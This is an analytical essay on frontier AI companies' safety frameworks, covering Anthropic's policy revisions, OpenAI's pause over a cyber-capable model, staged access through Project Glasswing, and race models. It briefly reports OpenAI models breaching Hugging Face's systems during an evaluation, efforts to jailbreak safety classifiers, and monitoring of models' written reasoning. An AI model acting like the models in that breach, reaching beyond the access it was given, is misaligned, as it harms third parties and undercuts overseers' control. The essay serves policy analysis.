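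Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of that model's risks but not a new account of its benefits. The published weighing therefore covers Anthropic's models as a group, and readers can't use it to judge whether the extra benefit of one more launch exceeds the extra risk.

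Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its case on misaligned AI. One is that severe misalignment running through a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training these models received, and direct tests of their behavior. The second and third lines lead it to conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

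Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail independently. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 10 and each line of evidence makes it three times less likely. With four independent lines, the odds fall to 1 to 810. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, the odds may fall only to 1 to 30. (These figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's.) One such assumption could be that models behave the same way whether or not they recognize a test. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

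OpenAI's framework uses a simpler test. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and large benefits don't make up for a failure. Somebody still has to decide what is sufficient, and it would be surprising if the product's value never influenced that decision. Anthropic's approach at least lets outsiders see and criticize the trade-off, but OpenAI's gives the public more protection on paper because a company can't justify exceeding the limit by predicting enormous benefits.

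### Rivals and marginal risk

A company that follows its framework may still lose customers to one that doesn't. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

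The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, and the public announcement in particular would embarrass the developer. However, the third condition is weaker than it looks. Once a rival's unprotected model is available, a second one may add little risk, so the condition is easiest to meet in the same situation that triggers the clause.

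Google also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, from the same month, counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta would then stop developing the model if it couldn't reduce the risk. Under that threshold, a model would no longer count as critical once a competitor released an equally capable one.

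Anthropic allows arguments from marginal risk but makes them harder to use. If it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must say so. It must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report unless the board and the Trust also agree.

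This clause is the best designed because it requires approval from people who don't run the company day to day, but it still accepts the argument. Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, and a competitor could say the same of Anthropic's models.

### What happened to the promise to pause

The best-known promise in any of these frameworks comes from Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, which PC Gamer quotes as saying it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable, and this commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

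Version 3.0 removed it on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

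Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it was hard to persuade others to act when a model approached one. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company to put in place. RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

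The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. It is a reason to drop the promise when a careless competitor is close behind, but not when the company is far ahead or its competitors are careful too. Anthropic kept commitments for those two cases, though only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

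If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

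Anthropic has no obligation to pause in the situation between these two cases, where companies are close together and nobody can be sure how careful the others are. That is roughly the present situation. Honoring the first commitment could still use up the company's entire lead, but the commitment requires clear evidence, which Anthropic will rarely have when competitors are so close.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the current version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to a quiet one, especially a quiet one just before a launch.

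In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still promised to halt further development of models at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough, which it had not yet done. It had to apply that rule in August 2026.

### The rules in use

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, described preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was developing, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI had also just dealt with an incident in which its models, during an evaluation, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

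Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had paused certain frontier training runs. The company also began to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company set out the stronger safeguards that release would require.

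Because of the framework, a test result led OpenAI to interrupt profitable work and pay for more monitoring. But OpenAI decided what the Critical level required when it already had a model waiting, and a company in that position has a strong reason to choose safeguards it can install quickly. It is also unclear how independent the people who assess such models still were. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

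Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November shows how much judgment remains even after extensive testing. The system card, dated November 9, had to address several of the thresholds above. On biology, participants relied on the model in the bacteriophage exercise, which suggests that it replaces some expertise. But their low scores suggest that it can't yet take a team through the whole process, which is what the threshold for new weapons requires. A bacteriophage is also not a weapon, so someone must judge how far success with a bacteriophage would carry over to a weapon.

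The threshold for automated AI research proved even harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. One year would then bring two years' worth of normal progress. If developers would ordinarily make training nine times more effective in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, they would have to make it about 81 times more effective. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

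According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the system card concludes that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. But someone who read only the system card would think the company was still below the threshold.

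Crossing the line did not by itself require Anthropic to withdraw or delay anything. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all important AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends a far stricter standard for the industry, which would require a strong argument that not even a malicious employee with full access, or the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

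On November 30, three weeks after the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two slowdowns. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the training delay was not caused by a security incident.

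Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Few rules limit internal use, and this one does so for only one purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei would like a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic is trying out a much shorter version of his proposal.

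These measures are evidence against the view that a company will never stop without a binding promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted a delay that he considers very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have cost less than he feared. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although one day's price movement is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. Because Anthropic chose these measures itself, it can end them as soon as it judges that it is ready.

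### Can a company bind itself?

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, and reduces them, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%.

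Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specify which capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown dangers. The lack of a numerical limit is understandable, because the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. The failure to specify capabilities is harder to excuse, because a company can do that without knowing any probability.

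A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is careless, because it may do more than it publishes. A company may also publish good rules and ignore them. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which still included the promise to pause. Google and Meta have also replaced the versions it examined. According to the newer independent analysis, Google's version 3.1 is an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and a higher security standard, although the analysis criticizes the governance section.

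The companies argue that they need to be able to change rules written for technology that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. An early version of its rules required it to repeat its full set of evaluations every three months, and it found that this pushed staff to test often rather than well. It also argues that a fixed list of safeguards is too rigid for future models, since nobody knows which protections will work best.

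Flexible rules have had effects, too. Anthropic says that its policy drove it to develop better filters against biological weapons, which it put in place in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Some of the ideas in these frameworks later entered laws that require developers to publish such documents. OpenAI now has a separate document to meet that requirement, its Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI (2026) describes its voluntary framework as the foundation of its approach.

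Critics answer that a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when whoever made it will most want to change it. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards, and it withdrew that commitment when it saw that it might not be able to achieve the later safeguards. The company's critics have since become more hostile. Nolan reports that in November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

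The record of changes supports neither side completely. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes made it looser. In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold for automated research would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before. Four months later, the company announced that it had met even this narrower threshold, although the change could have been a convenient way to avoid it.

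A self-written rule can make a change of course visible. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed, and its board must approve the new version after consulting the Trust. That gives employees, journalists and investors a chance to object, and it probably prevents some changes that managers would otherwise make in private. But the rule can't stop a company from changing course if its leaders and board agree that the old rule has become too burdensome. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its policy recommends that third parties, ideally under national regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

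## Giving some users access first

Companies use their safety frameworks mainly to decide whether they may release a model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this leaves open how to release a model that passes but could still do damage if misused. Staged access is a middle course between releasing such a model to everyone and withholding it. If the model goes first to the people who would have to defend against that misuse, they can prepare before a wider release.

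OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged the release by model size, but anyone could download each version, and the company could not take any of them back. It also had less control over the timing than it seemed to, because two Brown University researchers published a replica of the full model in August.

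Developers that keep their models on their own servers can give some users access before others. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for controlling access to AI with strong hacking abilities so that defenders gain the advantage. The paper warns that restrictions can't completely keep out adversaries, who can use an open model slightly behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own.

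### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that not all of those developers would be careful.

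Project Glasswing was Anthropic's interim plan. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model would later cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

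The best-documented results come from Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed the 271 flaws its developers had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) adds that 180 of the 271 flaws were high-severity, and that Mozilla averaged about 21 security fixes a month in 2025.

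Other partners found flaws quickly too. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

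Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched across all levels of severity. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The count also came early in the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so it is weak evidence of how many they would eventually fix.

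In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious, objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could have kept its public tally current. Garrity (2026), who has tracked the project since its launch, notes that Anthropic did not update its list of disclosures from May 22 until the project was nearly five months old.

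Schneier's doubts about the model itself are less convincing. Mozilla's team had gained some practice between the two Firefox versions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

Finding more flaws does not necessarily reduce attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked for an effect on attacks by comparing large US technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

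The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell only because firms disclosed twice as many flaws, while the number exploited did not change. One serious fear was that attackers would exploit the additional flaws, but Mosk found no evidence that they did. Any larger benefit would come later, when attackers get similar models but the flaws have already been fixed.

### One trained model in two versions

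On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. It wanted to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

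The two statements are hard, but not impossible, to reconcile. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work may have been almost finished on June 2. Still, a software company that planned its defenses around the first statement would have expected more than a week's notice.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and are the same trained model. Fable 5's classifiers pass risky requests, including attempts at distillation, to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters.

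According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, because this safety margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the harmless requests inside it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test.

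A US government order took Fable 5 offline from June 12 until July 1. Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier that stopped one reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The new design was much better for ordinary users. In April, programmers and scientists with no interest in hacking had to wait for the whole model because one of its abilities was dangerous. From June, they could use nearly everything else, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

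OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic has kept its two versions through every update. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are again identical underneath, and that only vetted organizations can get Mythos.

Staged access has come to mean two things. Glasswing began as a head start, which protects people only if defenders use the time well. It has become a lasting division between vetted and unvetted users, which protects people as long as the filters and the vetting work.

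### How long should a head start be?

*The Oracle's Gambit* models the head start as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and commits to a head start of W weeks. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has only the previous one until week W. If W is zero, both get the new model immediately, as in an ordinary public release. The lab can also impose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

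The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of users then install the patch each week, so everyone is protected after nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw, which a published patch can also reveal, and produce a working attack. Once the attack works, the attacker can do damage every week in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch.

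The lab wants to limit the damage, but it also loses something for each week that it holds the model back. Its payoff is

defender's welfare − c × W

where c is the weekly cost of delay. An embargo counts as 48 weeks. Welfare is negative because it consists of the damage from attacks and a small cost for the defender's work. One unit is the damage an attack does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. Landolt and colleagues set c at 0.05 in their main calculation.

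The chance that a step succeeds in a given week depends on the AI model. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chances for the defender are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it, and shipping always takes one week. A step with a chance q of success takes 1/q weeks on average, so the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

The attacker has the same chance of finding the flaw and a 0.26 chance of producing an attack, which works out to 7.1 weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, but it covers only one flaw and leaves out the attacker's second route.

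| Who has which AI model | Patch ships after | Attack is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both the attacker and the defender get Mythos Preview, the patch ships three weeks sooner and the attack is ready more than four weeks sooner, so the attacker's lead doubles. If only the defender gets it, the patch ships a week and a half before the attack is ready.

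Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of tasks, but how badly equal access turns out also depends on which side a new model helps more. In the top row, the defender has the same list and still ships a patch first, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was bad at producing attacks. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of producing an attack nearly doubled, while the chance of writing a patch rose by less than a third.

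In the full game, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare changes little, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Patches ship much sooner, but attacks also begin sooner, and users install patches no faster than before. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in place.

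Welfare improves when the defender has a newer model than the attacker. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, welfare rises from −13.22 to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. An embargo doesn't give the defender this advantage because both sides keep the old model.

If delay is costly to a lab, it will eventually give everyone access. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release with no head start and cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the lab's delay cost of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 leaves a net gain of 2.28.

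Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. In the game, users take nine weeks to install a patch after it ships, so even a patch shipped on the day of the announcement would not have reached the last users until June 9. Some partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement, but the head start was still well short of 24 weeks.

However, the game doesn't include safeguards, so a public release gives attackers all the new model's capabilities. Fable 5 instead passed attackers' hacking requests to Opus 4.8. As long as the filters worked, attackers gained little on June 9 and defenders kept their head start. The unfiltered version was still restricted in early December, almost 35 weeks after the announcement. Counting until the unfiltered version's release, Anthropic has waited longer than the optimal wait in the game.

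A rival can end the head start earlier. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By early September, OpenAI had confirmed Astra's hacking abilities. A real lab can't control how long attackers stay a generation behind, even though it decides how long to hold back its own model.

### How far to trust the 168 days

The whole calculation depends on weekly chances of success that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who estimated these probabilities from benchmark results and system cards.

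To test the conclusion, the researchers varied these estimates at random, 150 times for each new model. Some head start remained the best choice in 95% of the trials for Mythos Preview. But the variation came from disagreements within the panel, whose five characters were played by the same language model and may well share its mistakes. The result shows that the conclusion holds despite those disagreements, but it might still change with better data.

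The length of the head start is even less certain. The best choice drops from 24 weeks to 12 when there is one flaw instead of two, largely because the defender can take only one step a week and two flaws mean twice as much work, whereas Microsoft has thousands of engineers to deal with its thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay instead of measuring it. They tried a range of values and picked one for which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. They say the game identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration.

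They also varied each ability separately and found that the ability to write and test patches affected the defender's welfare most. Patching was also a bottleneck in Glasswing, where open-source maintainers couldn't keep up with Anthropic's reports. Helping maintainers fix flaws faster might do as much good as a longer head start, without making the public wait.

The game also assumes that the attacker gets nothing before week W. That assumption failed for Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Citing Bloomberg, Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks later.

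These users apparently did no damage, and a few hobbyists are not the same as every criminal group in the world. But a leak to serious attackers would end the head start for them while honest users went on waiting, which combines the costs of secrecy with the dangers of release. The risk also grows with the number of partners. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking access during the head start, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 22%. With 200, it is 63%. (The 0.5% is purely illustrative.)

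Finally, the game covers only cyberattacks, where defenders can remove the weakness that the attacker needs. A head start would do much less against a biological weapon, because defenders can't remove people's vulnerability to it in nine weeks. For biological risks, vetting instead lets trusted researchers use a dangerous ability without opening it to everyone, and it has no obvious end date.

### Who gets to go first

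Giving some defenders early access leaves others behind, and in April Anthropic chose who would get it. Most of the named partners were large American companies. According to Axios, organizations spent the next two months lobbying privately for access. A security firm with Mythos can offer its customers something that competitors without it may be unable to match. Anthropic also makes money by selling the restricted model to the organizations it admits. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organizations in June and declined to name them. Outsiders therefore could not judge the selection.

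Small organizations also complained about confidentiality terms, which at first limited what partners could tell others about the flaws they found. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, after pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that secrecy put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Quartz (2026) quotes a congressman's letter to Amodei on the subject.

Mosk concludes that the restricted release also leaves firms in some countries with less secure software than firms in others. Some Americans may welcome that for Russian and Chinese firms, but hospitals and banks elsewhere run those firms' software too. US allies can't rely on access either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly among the organizations added in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA lost access later that month after the order,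 while Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept the preview version.

Anthropic's main defense is that its partners' work protects far more people than the partners themselves, as Mozilla's work protects Firefox users. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organizations it added in June, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. Mosk found another indirect benefit. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws found fewer in the partners' software and reported more in other companies' software instead. These benefits do little for a hospital that depends on old software its supplier no longer updates, or for one that takes months to install a patch.

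The company has also begun sharing the model's results with customers who don't have direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a separate product. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, and in October it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. These changes address much of the complaint from smaller firms, though the firms had to wait more than four months for them.

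Giving everyone unrestricted access in April would have included the attackers, so the fairness objection is a weak argument for doing that and a better one against letting the seller choose who gets access. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers Anthropic's choices reasonable but warns that the next company's might not be. Published criteria, a public list of partners and a way to appeal a rejection would help, and none of them would require giving access to any more attackers. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing, but eight months later, organizations that want Mythos still apply to Anthropic.

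## How competition changes the decision

Competition can push a developer to release a model sooner than it otherwise would. But even a company without competitors may release a model earlier than is best for society, because it considers only its own gains and losses.

### The company's share of the gamble

Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to the public, and the developer captures $1 billion of that. The release also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should expect to lose $10 billion overall. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is $0.5 billion and it expects to come out $0.5 billion ahead, so its managers could choose to release even if they knew the risk exactly.

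Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give a test for which way a company will err. It compares two ratios. The first is the total damage divided by the damage the company would bear, which is 40 in this example. The second is the total benefit divided by the company's share, which is 10. A company is too eager if the first ratio is larger and too cautious if the second is. To make the ratios equal, the company would have to bear $2 trillion of the damage, four times its own value, so liability law alone could not close the gap.

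A company can also be too cautious. Suppose a model for medical advice is again worth $10 billion to the public and $1 billion to its developer, but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $300 billion in damage. The developer would bear $200 billion of that in compensation and lost business. Releasing the model has an expected gain of $7 billion for society but an expected loss of $1 billion for the developer. The developer therefore doesn't release it, because it would bear most of the damage while patients received most of the benefit.

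If two more months of testing would halve the risk in the first example, the delay would avoid $10 billion of expected damage, of which only $0.25 billion would have fallen on the company. If the company has no competitor and would lose $0.1 billion in sales by waiting, it waits. If a competitor would take 40% of the market during those two months, waiting would cost the company $0.4 billion, so it releases now.

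Choi and colleagues study two firms facing such a choice. Each can release immediately or test first, and the first to release keeps more than half of the market. They find that the firms are more likely to rush when their models have the same flaws. A head start is most valuable if the rival's model will also prove safe, because a rival with an unsafe model would have to leave the market anyway. Each firm may also rush only because it expects the other to, even if both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

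Shared flaws can have the opposite effect when testing is unreliable, because each firm then has a reason to wait and learn from the other's release. The firms may therefore release early less often than would be best for the two of them together. All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous model without further damage, which is not possible once people have downloaded the weights.

### Racing to the precipice

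*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of the n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

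Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

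s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team in the larger group is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
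|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost none.

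That result depends on the slightest lead being enough to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later study of races between states, finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A small lead is less decisive in today's AI market than in the 2013 model, since several developers sell similar systems. But the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and can test each other's products, so they have reason to believe the race is close.

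A company can have enmity toward its rivals without hating them, if it thinks they are careless. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports on a December 1 open letter by Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic thinks it must have the most capable models because no other lab will take the right precautions, and that this belief has sped up the race. In the table, five teams that know nothing about capabilities run a 20% risk at an enmity of 0.5 and a 60% risk at 1. Anthropic could be right about its rivals and still make the race more dangerous by acting on that belief.

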